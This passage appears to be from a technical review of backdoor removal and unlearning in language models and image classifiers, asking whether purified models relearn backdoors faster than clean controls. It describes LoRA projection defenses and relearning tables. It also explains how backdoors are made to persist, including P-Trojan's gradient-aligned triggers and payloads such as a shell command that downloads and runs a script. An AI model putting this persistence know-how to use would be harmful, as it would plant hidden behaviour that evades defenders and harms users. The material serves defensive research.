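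Several defended models were retrained on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired by fine-pruning or by CLP, which prunes channels with unusually large weights, regained a high attack success rate with as few as 50 examples. The rate rose much more slowly in models repaired by OrthoPurify.

Models treated with CLP began relearning with much higher attack success rates than fine-pruned models. In the main experiments, the rates for the two backdoors were 60% and 51% after CLP, compared with 0.6% and 3.7% after fine-pruning. The gap between OrthoPurify and fine-pruning is therefore more useful, and it suggests that OrthoPurify removes more of what makes relearning easy.

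Yang and colleagues conclude that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. Testing this claim would require the curve for a model that never had the backdoor, but they compare the purified models only with each other and with an undefended one. The original attack used about 300 poisoned examples (10% of 3,000), so a clean model would probably learn the backdoor well before the right-hand end of the plot.

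### The same problem in knowledge unlearning

Researchers who try to make models forget facts face the same problem. *BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method and tests it on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. On one part of TOFU, the method scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, against 0.83 for a competing method, PDU. Both methods did worse after one pass of retraining on the forgotten facts. Since that pass would also teach the facts to a model that had never seen them, the drop alone can't show how much knowledge had survived.

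The rise in accuracy during relearning is also hard to compare between methods that start from different levels. For this reason, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material. Its own method still led to less recovery in this comparison.

If a model's attack success rate is 60% before retraining, it can rise by only 40 points, so scoring the rise would make a poor removal method look resistant to relearning. R compares final rates instead, but it therefore also counts any backdoor behavior that remained before retraining. Reporting R at a budget of zero as well distinguishes this remaining behavior from behavior that retraining restored.

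Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, compare rises instead, and subtract the control's. They study knowledge graphs, networks of facts in which a model represents each person, place or thing by a list of numbers. If S is a score for how highly a model ranks the forgotten facts, their measure is

leakage = [S(unlearned, after update) − S(unlearned)] − [S(control, after update) − S(control)].

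The control is a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten facts, and the update trains both models on other true facts. The control's score rises too, because facts in a graph help predict one another. In language models, the control's gain can be zero. Fazel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that had never seen the facts about invented authors learned none of them from harmless fine-tuning.

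On one standard graph, the unlearning method GraphDPO had lowered scores for the forgotten facts almost to the control's level. After the update, those scores rose more than the control's, and the extra rise was about as large as the drop GraphDPO had produced. To forget a fact, the method changes the numbers that represent the entities in it, which also damages true facts about those entities. Later training repairs the true facts by moving the numbers back, which also restores the forgotten fact. The researchers' method is designed to account for this repair in advance, and it leaked 46% to 82% less than the strongest existing method, depending on the graph and model.

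A backdoor could return in the same way. If removal damages a model's ordinary abilities, a user who repairs them with clean fine-tuning may partly undo the removal.

### Retraining language models with the original trigger

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran relearning tests on a behaviour much like that of the capitals model. They trained language models to choose a wrong multiple-choice option when a planted hint pointed to it, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had given that answer. The exploit rate is how often the hint changes the model's answer to the wrong option, counting only questions the model gets right without the hint.

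The researchers then suppressed the behaviour in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 1,000 hinted questions with correct reasoning and answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers. Their own method, PEARL, also makes the model practise recovering from bad answers it has already begun. They then retrained the resulting models either on the data that had taught the behaviour or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The last row shows results for the original GPT-OSS-20B model before and after it first learned to follow the hints.

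| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples of the behaviour | After 6,000 benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |
| Original model | 26.1% | 70.3% | not given |

The rise in the exploit rate is no evidence that the original training left a residue, because the suppressed models learned the behaviour less readily than an ordinary model. The original model had an exploit rate of 26.1% before it was trained to follow hints, and its first 2,000 training examples raised that to 70.3%. If the training settings were similar, R for SFT is about 35.5 − 70.3 = −35 points.

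In these results, some methods protect a model longer than others, though their ranking can change. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT and PEARL were both at about 7.5% after 500 examples, but SFT protected the model better at 2,000.

### Retraining with a new trigger

Training the model on a new trigger for the same payload would help show what survived purification. Suppose the purified capitals model relearns "Quartz ledger:" from a few examples but needs as many examples as the control to learn "Copper almanac:". Then what survived is probably specific to the old phrase. If the model learns both quickly, the part that makes it agree with wrong guesses has probably survived too. The new trigger would be especially useful after OSFT, which may slow only the relearning of the old phrase.

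Researchers have hardly tried this on language models. Iwahana and colleagues found that different triggers for the same payload changed a model's activations in similar ways, so a new trigger might reuse what the old one left behind.

### Retraining on benign data only

In He and colleagues' experiment, training on benign data alone nearly doubled the SFT model's exploit rate, from 5.9% to 11.1%. That is less than half of the original model's 26.1%, so the model may just have been returning to its ordinary tendency to trust hints. Training the original model on the same 6,000 examples would help test this explanation.

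*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) includes such a control. The researchers planted backdoors during pretraining and put the models through three standard stages of further training. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, one kind of backdoor had an ASR of 0.8% after pretraining, 8.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.8% at the end. A clean model stayed at 0.0% throughout, so even these low rates come from the poison. It is less certain that the backdoor grew stronger, because the interval around the 8.7% runs from 0.6% to 13.7%.

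Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied models with a backdoor that made them answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" to film reviews. They fine-tuned the models twice on clean data, first on film reviews and then on code and mathematics with some film reviews mixed in.

| Model | Trigger | ASR at release | After first round | After second round |
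|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Tokens chosen to make poisoning easy | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Tokens chosen to make poisoning easy | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan, the researchers' own attack, searches for trigger tokens that make the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses, g_c and g_b, point in similar directions. A small clean training step of size η changes the backdoor loss by about −η g_b·g_c, so when the gradients are aligned, later fine-tuning on clean data lowers the backdoor loss too. In one comparison, P-Trojan raised the cosine similarity of the gradients, measured at the model's final layer, from 0.20 to 0.60.

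The protection weakened when the second round contained no film reviews, and P-Trojan's ASR on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%. The backdoor lasted best when the user tried to preserve the model's skill at the original task.

The rise from 4% to 17% in the second row happened without any poisoned data. All the published rates are whole percentages, which suggests 100 test prompts, and with that many prompts the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. A tester who stopped after the first round would have thought the backdoor was almost gone.

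Other studies also disagree about whether clean training removes backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that further pretraining on clean data did not remove a backdoor. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), benign fine-tuning did remove backdoors that made models write out a fixed key, although the new data never contained the trigger. The researchers suggest that their result differs from that of *Sleeper Agents* because the backdoored behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* was closer to the later training data. They also counted only exact copies of the key, so a model that got one character wrong would have been counted as free of the backdoor.

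### Why test with retraining if an attacker could plant a new backdoor?

One objection to relearning tests is that anyone able to retrain a model on poisoned examples can plant a new backdoor, so it may not matter that an old one returns faster.

The tester retrains the purified model to measure whether any of the backdoor remains, not to simulate an attack. If the model relearns the backdoor much faster than a suitable control does, some of the backdoor remains regardless of who has access to the weights, which refutes a claim of erasure.

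How much the residue helps an attacker depends on what the attacker can do. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who slip examples into training data, edit weights directly, distribute adapters or upload data to a fine-tuning service. An old backdoor adds little for someone who can edit the weights, but someone who can slip only a few examples into a large dataset may depend on it. In Min and colleagues' experiment, five images among 1,000 fully restored the patch backdoor after ANP, while the attack success rate on a clean model stayed at 0.2%.

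But ten such images would already have significantly affected the clean model. For that trigger, the residue may have reduced the number of poisoned images an attacker needed by only about half, so the objection is partly right about the danger, even though it isn't a valid criticism of the test.

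## Why a removed backdoor returns in low-rank adapters

Deleting a LoRA adapter restores the clean base model, which can serve as the control in a relearning test. Fu and Gao used this control to test whether a backdoor that had stopped working in an adapter was really gone.

The trigger in their rank-8 adapters, which had 50 poisoned examples among 1,050, was the code comment "/* cf_debug_mode */", and the malicious command downloads a script and runs it. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on three sets of prompts:

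- 12 instructions followed by the exact trigger,
- the same 12 instructions with each of 20 suffixes, which makes 240 prompts,
- 50 new instructions with each of the 20 suffixes, which makes 1,000 prompts.

The third set matters because their removal method is computed from the same 12 instructions that the two smaller sets use.

### How different models respond to the suffixes

The 20 suffixes include the exact trigger, the trigger in other comment styles and in capitals, unrelated debugging comments, and the plain strings "hello" and "123". Including the exact trigger inflates the average. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, an ASR of 5.4% means the attack succeeded on 13 of 240 prompts, and 12 of those 13 used the exact trigger. The fifth column below excludes the exact trigger from the average.

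| Model | Weights stored in | Exact trigger | All 20 suffixes | Other 19 (calculated) | All 20, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16 bits | 100% | 60.4% | 58% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16 bits | 50% | 6.7% | 4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 bits | 100% | 34.2% | 31% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 bits | 100% | 5.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 bits | 100% | 12.9% | 8% | 0.0% |
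| InternLM2.5-1.8B | 4 bits | 100% | 5.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Spark-X2.6-4B | 4 bits | 100% | 17.5% | 13% | 16.2% |

Fu and Gao conclude that small models learn a broad trigger and larger models learn a specific one. The smallest model does respond far more broadly than the rest, but the 7B model responds to more variants than the 3B model. Storing the 1.5B model at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision also raised its response to the other suffixes from 4% to 31%. All models larger than 1.5B used 4-bit precision, so size is only one possible explanation for the differences between models.

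Backdoors also differ in which features of the trigger a variant must share to activate them. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned an adapter for a 1.5B Qwen model that detects prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input. The trigger was a reference to one RFC, a numbered document that defines an internet standard. The backdoor fired on a reference to any RFC, but not on similar citations of ISO, OWASP or NIST documents. A tester would therefore have found the trigger broad if they changed only the number, but narrow if they changed only the issuing body.

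### Removing one direction from each matrix

The adapter adds βBAz to a layer's output, where z is the layer's input. If a suffix changes the input by Δz, the adapter's contribution changes by

δ = βBAΔz.

Fu and Gao calculated this change for 12 instructions and six suffixes, which gave 72 vectors for each of the 168 adapted matrices in the 0.5B model. For each matrix they found the direction u along which the 72 vectors varied most, and projected it out of B in the usual way:

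B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B.

The edit left A unchanged. Each matrix needs its own direction u, because they respond to the trigger in very different directions. Using one direction for all matrices with outputs of the same size reduced the attack success rate only to 24%. Using separate directions reduced it from 60.4% to 0.0% on the 240 prompts and from 70.3% to 0.0% on the 1,000 prompts.

The defender doesn't need the trigger for this. On an adapter with three triggers, Fu and Gao calculated u from polite endings such as ", thank you" and still got an attack success rate of 0.0% on all 1,000 prompts.

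To see why this works, break B into its singular directions. B turns an input along v₁ into an output along u₁ and stretches it by σ₁, turns v₂ into u₂ and stretches it by σ₂, and so on, with σ₁ the largest. Then for any change a = AΔz,

tan∠(Ba, u₁) ≤ (σ₂/σ₁) tan∠(a, v₁).

If σ₁ is three times σ₂, an input change at 60° to v₁ produces an output change at no more than 30° to u₁. Almost any suffix therefore produces a change roughly along u₁, B's strongest output direction. For the polite endings, the median cosine between the measured direction and u₁ was 0.90.

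The method removes whatever the adapter does most strongly, without identifying the backdoor. Fu and Gao applied it to a clean adapter that had learned to answer in about 56 characters, where the base model used 141. After the projection, its answers averaged 119 characters. In the poisoned adapters, the strongest effect happened to include the switch from a normal answer to a fixed one. One adapter had two triggers, one for the shell command and one for a phishing message in Chinese, and removing a single direction from each matrix stopped both.

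### Retraining on five poisoned examples

For the relearning test, Fu and Gao merged each purified adapter into the base model, attached a new rank-8 adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. They measured the attack success rate on the 12 instructions after each pass through the five examples.

| Starting model | Before retraining | After one pass | After two passes | Average loss in first pass |
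|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Adapter with B set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |
| Untouched base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Adapter trained only on benign data | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.020 |

In the previous section's notation, R is 100 points at a budget of five examples and one pass, and zero at two passes.

If the loss is the usual average over tokens, a loss of 0.399 during the first pass corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.399, or 67%, for each token of the payload. The base model's typical probability was 10%.

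Other ways of editing the adapter did no better. Fine-pruning, removing B's largest singular component, and applying a version of adversarial neuron pruning each led to an ASR of 100% after one pass. A method by Li and Kim that projects both the adapter's input and output sides led to 92% or 97%, depending on how they chose the directions. Rounding the projected B to 2 bits, which destroys most of the detail in its weights, still led to 92% after one pass.

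Fu and Gao also tested their own versions of two recently published defences, so these results are weaker evidence about the original methods. Their version of NEEDLE still had an ASR of 58% before retraining, so its return to 100% is not surprising. The other defence, *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), adds a refusal direction to the model's activations while it runs and never changes the adapter. Fu and Gao instead built a similar correction into the adapter's B matrix, and their version's ASR rose from 0% to 100% after one pass of retraining. The published method plainly suppresses the backdoor rather than removing it, since the original adapter is still there when the patch is switched off.

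Twelve prompts are enough to distinguish 0% from 100%, but one training run could be a fluke. Fu and Gao therefore repeated the test on the three-trigger adapter with 50 prompts and three random seeds. The result was again 100% for the projected adapter and 0% for the base model after one pass, but the losses were much closer than in the first test, at 1.649 and 2.266. The paper lists the same norm for this adapter as for the single-trigger one to four decimal places, which is unlikely for two separately trained adapters. One of the entries may be wrong, and the very large gap in loss may apply only to the single-trigger adapter.

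With the phishing message as the payload, the projected adapter also reached 100% attack success after one pass, but the base model reached 25%, so R was 75 points.

The retraining data contained no clean examples, and the relearning tables report ASR only on triggered prompts. Some retrained models may therefore have learned to output the command with or without the trigger. Even if they did, the projected model would still have learned to output it faster than the base model did.

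### What the projection leaves behind

The trigger-related change δ has a part p along the removed direction u and a part q at right angles to it. Projection deletes p and leaves q. Since the two are perpendicular,

‖δ‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖².

Fu and Gao found that the remaining change had 58.3% of the original length, or 34% of the original squared length. The projection therefore removed less than half of the trigger's effect as measured by length, and about two thirds as measured by squared length.

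The ASR can still be zero because the payload appears only when the total push towards it is strong enough. Suppose the trigger originally supplies a push of 100, and the model writes the command when the push reaches 70. After projection the trigger supplies 58, so the command never appears. Retraining then has to add only 12, compared with 70 in the base model. These numbers are invented and a real model is not this simple, but Fu and Gao's results for Spark-X2.6-4B fit the idea. They multiplied all of B by a constant, which weakens the backdoor without removing any direction.

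| B multiplied by | ASR with the exact trigger |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0% |

At 0.3, every direction of the backdoor is still in the adapter at 30% of its strength, and the ASR is zero.

Fu and Gao also give an argument about gradients. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on a poisoned example, and let a = Az be A's response to that example. The gradient with respect to B′ is

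∇L = β · mean(g aᵀ).

The projection made uᵀB′ equal to zero. After one training step of size η, the component along u is

uᵀB₁ = −ηβ · mean((uᵀg) aᵀ).

The gradient along u is nonzero as long as moving along u would make the payload more likely, so the first training step already starts to rebuild the removed direction. Because the projection didn't change A, the response a still contains the signal that A learned to extract from the trigger.

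The argument is correct, but it can't explain the relearning table by itself. It proves that the component along u becomes positive, which would also happen with a new adapter on a clean base model, but it doesn't prove that the component grows quickly. It also assumes that the old A and B continue to be trained. In the relearning test, Fu and Gao had merged both into the base model and started a new adapter, so the old A no longer guided the training. The head start in the table must have come from q, the part of the trigger's effect that the projection left in the merged weights.

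Merging also limits what the B = 0 row can show. Once merged, that model is identical to the base model, so the difference between its loss of 2.266 and the base model's 2.270 shows only how little the measurement varies between identical models. A user who kept training the adapter without merging it would still have the poisoned A, so the backdoor might come back sooner.

### How much has to be removed

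If the leftover part causes the fast return, removing more of it should slow the return. Fu and Gao tested this by repeating the projection up to six times, each time removing a new direction from both A and B.

| Rounds of projection | Length of trigger-related change left | Drop in B's norm | ASR after one pass | Average loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 19% | 100% | 0.424 |
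| 2 | 36.6% | 31% | 100% | 0.883 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 40% | 75% | 1.236 |
| 4 | 22.7% | 49% | 42% | 1.558 |
| 5 | 16.9% | 58% | 8% | 1.770 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 67% | 0% | 1.978 |

One round reduced the ASR to zero before retraining, so a defender relying on the usual test would have had no reason to do a second. It took six rounds for the ASR to stay at zero after one pass of retraining, and by then B had lost two thirds of its norm. All six versions reached an ASR of 100% after the second pass, as the base model did.

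Even the sixth version probably still differed slightly from the base model. Its loss of 1.978 is 0.29 below the base model's, whereas two identical models differed by 0.004. The loss can detect a residue too small to change the outcome of 12 prompts.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports a related pattern for forgotten knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers split the model's activations into perpendicular directions and ordered them by variance. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variance. Retraining then often reversed over 90% of the change along those directions, but much less along the others. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction k that comes back after T steps is about

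1 − exp(−cσ_k²T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If cσ_k²T is 3 for a strong direction, 95% of the change comes back. For a direction with a hundredth of that variance, only 3% does.

The proposed remedy makes unlearning act on the weaker directions. On questions about hacking, where the original model scored 57.6%, this alone lowered the score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Combined with a second technique, which removes the strong directions from each gradient, it lowered the score from 50.5% to 43.3%. The directions in that study come from the activations as a whole and not from a trigger, so the two results are only loosely comparable. Still, projecting out one dominant direction seems to be the kind of change that retraining reverses most easily.

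### Testing size against direction

Each round of projection also made the adapter smaller. The backdoor might therefore return quickly in the early rounds just because more of the adapter is left, whatever it contains. Fu and Gao ran several controls to rule this out.

In the most informative tests, the poisoned adapter's B matrix was either shuffled or randomly rotated. This scrambles the directions of the adapter's weight change but keeps its size at 4.38, compared with 3.46 for the projected adapter. After one pass of training, the attack success rate was 0%, and the losses were 2.255 and 2.369, about the same as for the base model. A larger weight change in the wrong directions therefore gave no head start.

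Two other controls were poisoned adapters with random noise added until their size matched that of the benign adapter, 10.09. Both had an attack success rate of 100% after one pass. But these adapters had not been purified, so their backdoors may never have stopped working. The two controls show only that a large adapter doesn't prevent relearning.

Scrambling B destroys everything the adapter learned, including how to answer the 1,000 benign instructions. The controls therefore show that the learned directions matter, but not that the ones related to the trigger are responsible. The benign adapter, which learned only from ordinary examples, was harder to poison than the base model, with an ASR of 42% after two passes. The projected adapter therefore most likely relearns faster because of something it learned from the poisoned examples. Applying the same projection to the benign adapter would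 provide an even closer control.

Fu and Gao also tested why the benign adapter resists by multiplying each of its B matrices by a random rotation Q, which preserves the size of the weight change and all of its singular values. The ASR after two passes rose from 42% to 100%, and the first-pass loss fell from 3.020 to 2.309. The resistance therefore came from the particular directions that benign training had produced. Rotation removes it because Q is exactly as likely as −Q, so Q and any overlap between the rotated weights and the gradient of the poisoned examples both average to zero.

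From this they conclude that removal alone can at best return the model to the base model's state, with an ASR of 0% after one pass and 100% after two. Erasure requires no more than that. A model that resisted the second pass would be harder to poison than one that never had the backdoor, which is useful but is a different property from erasure.

### Whether clean retraining began from the poisoned adapter

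Fu and Gao list "clean retraining" among the defences, and it seems to work better than any projection. The attack success rate stayed at 0% after one pass over the five poisoned examples and was mostly between 33% and 67% after two.

| Clean examples used | After one pass | After two passes | Average loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 2.265 |
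| 100 | 0% | 67% | 2.408 |
| 500 | 0% | 42% | 2.799 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 42% | 3.023 |
| 5,000 | 0% | 33% | 3.164 |

By the third pass, all of these models had an attack success rate of 100%. In the larger test with 50 prompts and three seeds, the model with 100 clean examples reached 7% after one pass and 76% after two, so its protection was weaker than it had appeared in the test with 12 prompts.

If Fu and Gao began with a new adapter instead of continuing to train the poisoned one, their table is not evidence that clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. They never state which they did, but the losses strongly suggest that they used a new adapter. A working backdoor gives the poisoned examples a loss close to zero. The two poisoned adapters with added noise, for instance, had losses of 0.057 and 0.073. Fifty clean examples could hardly have raised such a loss to 2.265, almost exactly the base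 model's value. An untrained adapter would start at that value, and the loss would then climb during benign training, as it does in the table. The 1,000-example version also appears to be the same adapter as the one trained only on benign data, since the paper gives the same training time for both.

If so, the defender in the table discards the suspect adapter and trains a replacement. This removes the backdoor, but the table doesn't show what clean fine-tuning would do to the adapter that contains it.

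Huo and colleagues did test that. They took adapters for solving school math problems and poisoned them with five kinds of trigger, each meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. They then continued training them on clean data. The table gives the average ASR over the five triggers.

| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 78.4% | 39.0% |
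| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 72.7% | 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 78.6% | 50.1% |

Clean fine-tuning had almost no effect. The Mistral row is weak evidence of this, because in *BackdoorLLM* an unpoisoned Mistral model complied with 83% of harmful requests. Llama chat models usually refuse more often, so most of the ASR in the first two rows probably comes from the backdoor. The payload may also have made the backdoor harder to remove, since training on mathematics does not train a model to refuse harmful requests again.

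The gradient formula suggests a more general reason. On clean data, the update to B is −ηβ · mean(g aᵀ), where a now comes from prompts without the trigger. Let a_t be the extra response that the trigger causes in A. The update changes the layer's reaction to the trigger by

−ηβ · mean(g (aᵀa_t)).

If a_t is perpendicular to the responses that ordinary prompts cause, aᵀa_t is zero and clean training doesn't change the reaction to the trigger. In practice a_t overlaps somewhat with those responses and A also changes, so some forgetting can occur, but we should expect it to be slow.

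*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* analyses a different case, in which the poison is in the frozen weights and the defender trains a clean adapter on top. Suppose the frozen weights prefer the attacker's label on a triggered input by a margin b, and each unit of the adapter's scale s shifts the margin by m towards the correct label. The correct label wins only if s is greater than b/m. In the paper's terms, the threshold is

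s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ),

where σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the frozen weights and of the adapter's weight change. The two ρ terms measure how much of that strength goes towards the attacker's label and towards the correct one. In BERT and RoBERTa models, the researchers found that σ_Δ was much smaller than σ_pre in every layer, which puts the threshold out of reach for an ordinary adapter. They blame the adapter's weakness and poor alignment more than its low rank.

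One experiment would connect these results by fine-tuning a poisoned adapter on clean data until its ASR reaches zero, then training it on the five poisoned examples.

### Replacing what the projection removes

Fu and Gao's stronger method, dual-subspace erasure (DSE), removes six of the adapter's eight directions from both A and B in one step. In the test with 50 prompts and three seeds, the ASR was 0% after one pass and 100% after two, the same as for the base model. DSE also worked when Fu and Gao chose the directions from polite endings.

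A second version, DSE-BA, replaces the six removed directions with the strongest parts of a benign adapter. Its results were close to the benign adapter's.

| Starting model | After one pass | After two passes | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 0% | 100% | 1.28 |
| DSE-BA | 1.3% | 43.3% | 9.89 |
| DSE-BA with 100 examples | 5.3% | 81.3% | 4.24 |
| Benign adapter | 0% | 42.0% | 10.09 |

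The last column suggests why they were so close. In squared terms, the part of the suspect adapter that DSE keeps makes up at most about 2% of the DSE-BA adapter. Nearly all the rest comes from the benign adapter. A defender who already has a good benign adapter for the task could use it and delete the suspect one. DSE-BA is worthwhile only if that 2% contains some skill that the benign adapter lacks.

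Projection can also remove skills the user wants. One poisoned adapter had learned to start every normal answer with a fixed heading. Removing one direction from each matrix reduced the share of answers in the right format from 100% to 86%, while fine-pruning left it at 94%. Each share comes from only 50 answers, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance, but removing six directions would presumably damage these skills more than removing one.

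### Where the projection failed outright

Projecting out one direction barely weakened the backdoor in Spark-X2.6-4B. The exact trigger still worked every time, so the ordinary attack success rate test was enough to reveal the failure.

Fu and Gao attribute the backdoor's return to its being spread over all eight channels of the adapter. They infer this from how far they had to scale B down before the payload disappeared. But scaling weakens all the channels equally, so it can't show how the backdoor is distributed among them. Although this backdoor kept working after losing a good part of its strength, a concentrated one could too. Removing two, then three, then more directions would test their explanation better.

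Projection can also make a backdoor worse if the defender applies it to the wrong layers. On the 0.5B model, Fu and Gao edited one group of layers at a time and kept the edit's total size the same. Editing the last eight layers lowered the ASR from 60% to 12.5%, but editing the first eight raised it to 71% and editing the middle eight raised it to 67%. They also report that edits to these earlier layers increased the false trigger rate from 8% to 67%, so the model gave the malicious command in response to most ordinary instructions. They suspect that damage to the early layers disrupts normal answers and leaves the memorised command as the easiest output to produce.

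### How far the results extend

The relearning results come from the 0.5B model, which also responded to the widest range of trigger variants. A larger model with a narrower trigger might keep less of the backdoor after projection, or it might relearn the backdoor faster because larger models often need fewer examples. Running the five-example test on the 3B and 7B adapters would show which.

Many of the figures are also based on only 12 prompts. At that sample size, the 95% interval for an ASR of 0% extends to 24%, and the interval for 42% runs from about 19% to 68%. The gap between 100% and 0% after one pass is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the clean-retraining results could easily change in a larger test.

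The contrast after one pass can make the practical danger look larger than it is. The untouched base model learned the payload on its second pass over five poisoned examples, so the residue saved an attacker only one pass. The residue could matter more to an attacker who can slip only a few examples into a large dataset, but this test included no clean data.

Adapters are also an unusually easy case for the defender, who knows that the backdoor is in A and B, can choose among at most eight directions per matrix, and has a clean base model to compare with. If the attacker poisoned the whole model, the defender has none of these advantages and can't delete just the part with the backdoor.

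## Checks inside the model

A tester can also look at the model's activations, whether the attacker poisoned an adapter or the whole model. The activations may show that the trigger still has an effect, even if it is too weak to produce the payload. After Fu and Gao's projection, for instance, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero, but more than half of the trigger's effect on the adapter, measured by length, remained.

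A change in a model's activations when the trigger appears is hard to interpret by itself, because the trigger's words would change the activations of any model, even one that never had a backdoor.

### Comparing activations with and without the trigger

NEEDLE, the removal method by Kim and colleagues, starts from a difference of means. At each layer, the researchers average the model's activations over its answers to triggered prompts, μ_t, and over its answers to ordinary prompts, μ_o. They subtract one from the other, remove the part that lies along μ_o, and scale the rest to length one:

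δ = μ_t − μ_o

b̃ = δ − (μ_oᵀδ / ‖μ_o‖²) μ_o

b = b̃ / ‖b̃‖.

The middle step protects the layer's average activity on ordinary prompts from a later edit along b.

Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, with μ_o = (2, 0) and μ_t = (3, 4). Then δ = (1, 4). Removing the part along μ_o, which is (1, 0), leaves b̃ = (0, 4), so b = (0, 1). The tester can score any activation h by bᵀh, which here is its second number. This score averages 0 on ordinary prompts and 4 on triggered ones. If the scores of ordinary prompts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the trigger moves the average by 40 standard deviations. Kim and colleagues measured a shift of about 39 standard deviations at layer 30 of a Gemma model that answered "You are stupid!" when triggered.

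Activations also depend on the text the model is writing. The poisoned model writes an insult with the trigger and a normal answer without it, so much of δ may come from the difference between the two answers. Once removal has made both answers normal, the gap shrinks simply because the answers no longer differ in this way, and the comparison adds little to the ASR. When Kim and colleagues estimated b for a backdoor that made the model refuse, they avoided this problem by placing the same normal answer after both versions of the prompt. A tester should do the same with the purified model.

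Where b is measured also matters. Removing b left Gemma's ASR at 100% when the researchers estimated it from the last token of the prompt, but reduced the ASR to 5.5% when they averaged over the whole answer. On a Qwen model, the corresponding ASRs were 9% and 2.5%. A tester who compares activations only at the end of the prompt could therefore miss the difference that produces the payload.

Kim and colleagues also translated b into the words it makes more likely. For the insult backdoor, these included "stupid" and "idiots". For a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code, they included "KEY" and "PRIVATE", but also "Bad" and "MAGIC", which are pieces of the trigger "BadMagic". The direction seems to mix recognizing the trigger with preparing the payload, so we can't tell from a high score along b which of the two remains.

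### The backdoor existence coefficient

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) was an early attempt to turn such comparisons into a single score. The paper covers image classifiers and CLIP. Its backdoor existence coefficient compares the poisoned model A, the purified model D and a clean model C.

1. Find the neurons in A that respond most to the trigger.
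2. Run all three models on triggered images and record the neurons in those positions.
3. At each layer, measure the similarity S between two models' recordings. The measure, centered kernel alignment, is 1 if both models arrange the images in the same way relative to one another.
4. Rescale the similarities so that C scores 0 and A scores 1, and average over the N layers:

BEC = (1/N) Σ (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA).

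If D has a similarity to A of 0.8 at some layer and C has 0.4, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.67.

The coefficient stayed high in many purified classifiers whose ASR was close to zero, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that the backdoors were dormant. To test this, they searched for a single small change to the trigger, applied to every image, that would make it work again. No pixel could change by more than 5% of the brightness range. In one version the attacker could read the model's weights, and in another could only query the model. The table gives averages over seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 for four removal methods, with clean models in the last row.

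| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| After FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| After SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| After FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| After i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Never backdoored | not given | 85.0% | 57.0% |

The last row weakens the conclusion considerably because, with the weights known, the search fooled clean models as often as models repaired with i-BAU. The evidence is stronger on TinyImageNet, where the search succeeded on 71% of images for purified models and 40% for clean ones. Across all four combinations of classifier and dataset, the averages were 79% for purified models and 62% for clean ones. The purified models were therefore more vulnerable, but most of the attacks would probably have succeeded without a backdoor. The searches by Abad and colleagues have the same problem.

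Zhu and colleagues also report that backdoors were usually easier to re-activate after defences with higher coefficients. For each backdoor, this correlation is based on only six defences. FST fits the pattern, with a notably high coefficient and a re-activation success rate of 96.5%, but FT-SAM had a relatively low coefficient and almost the same success rate.

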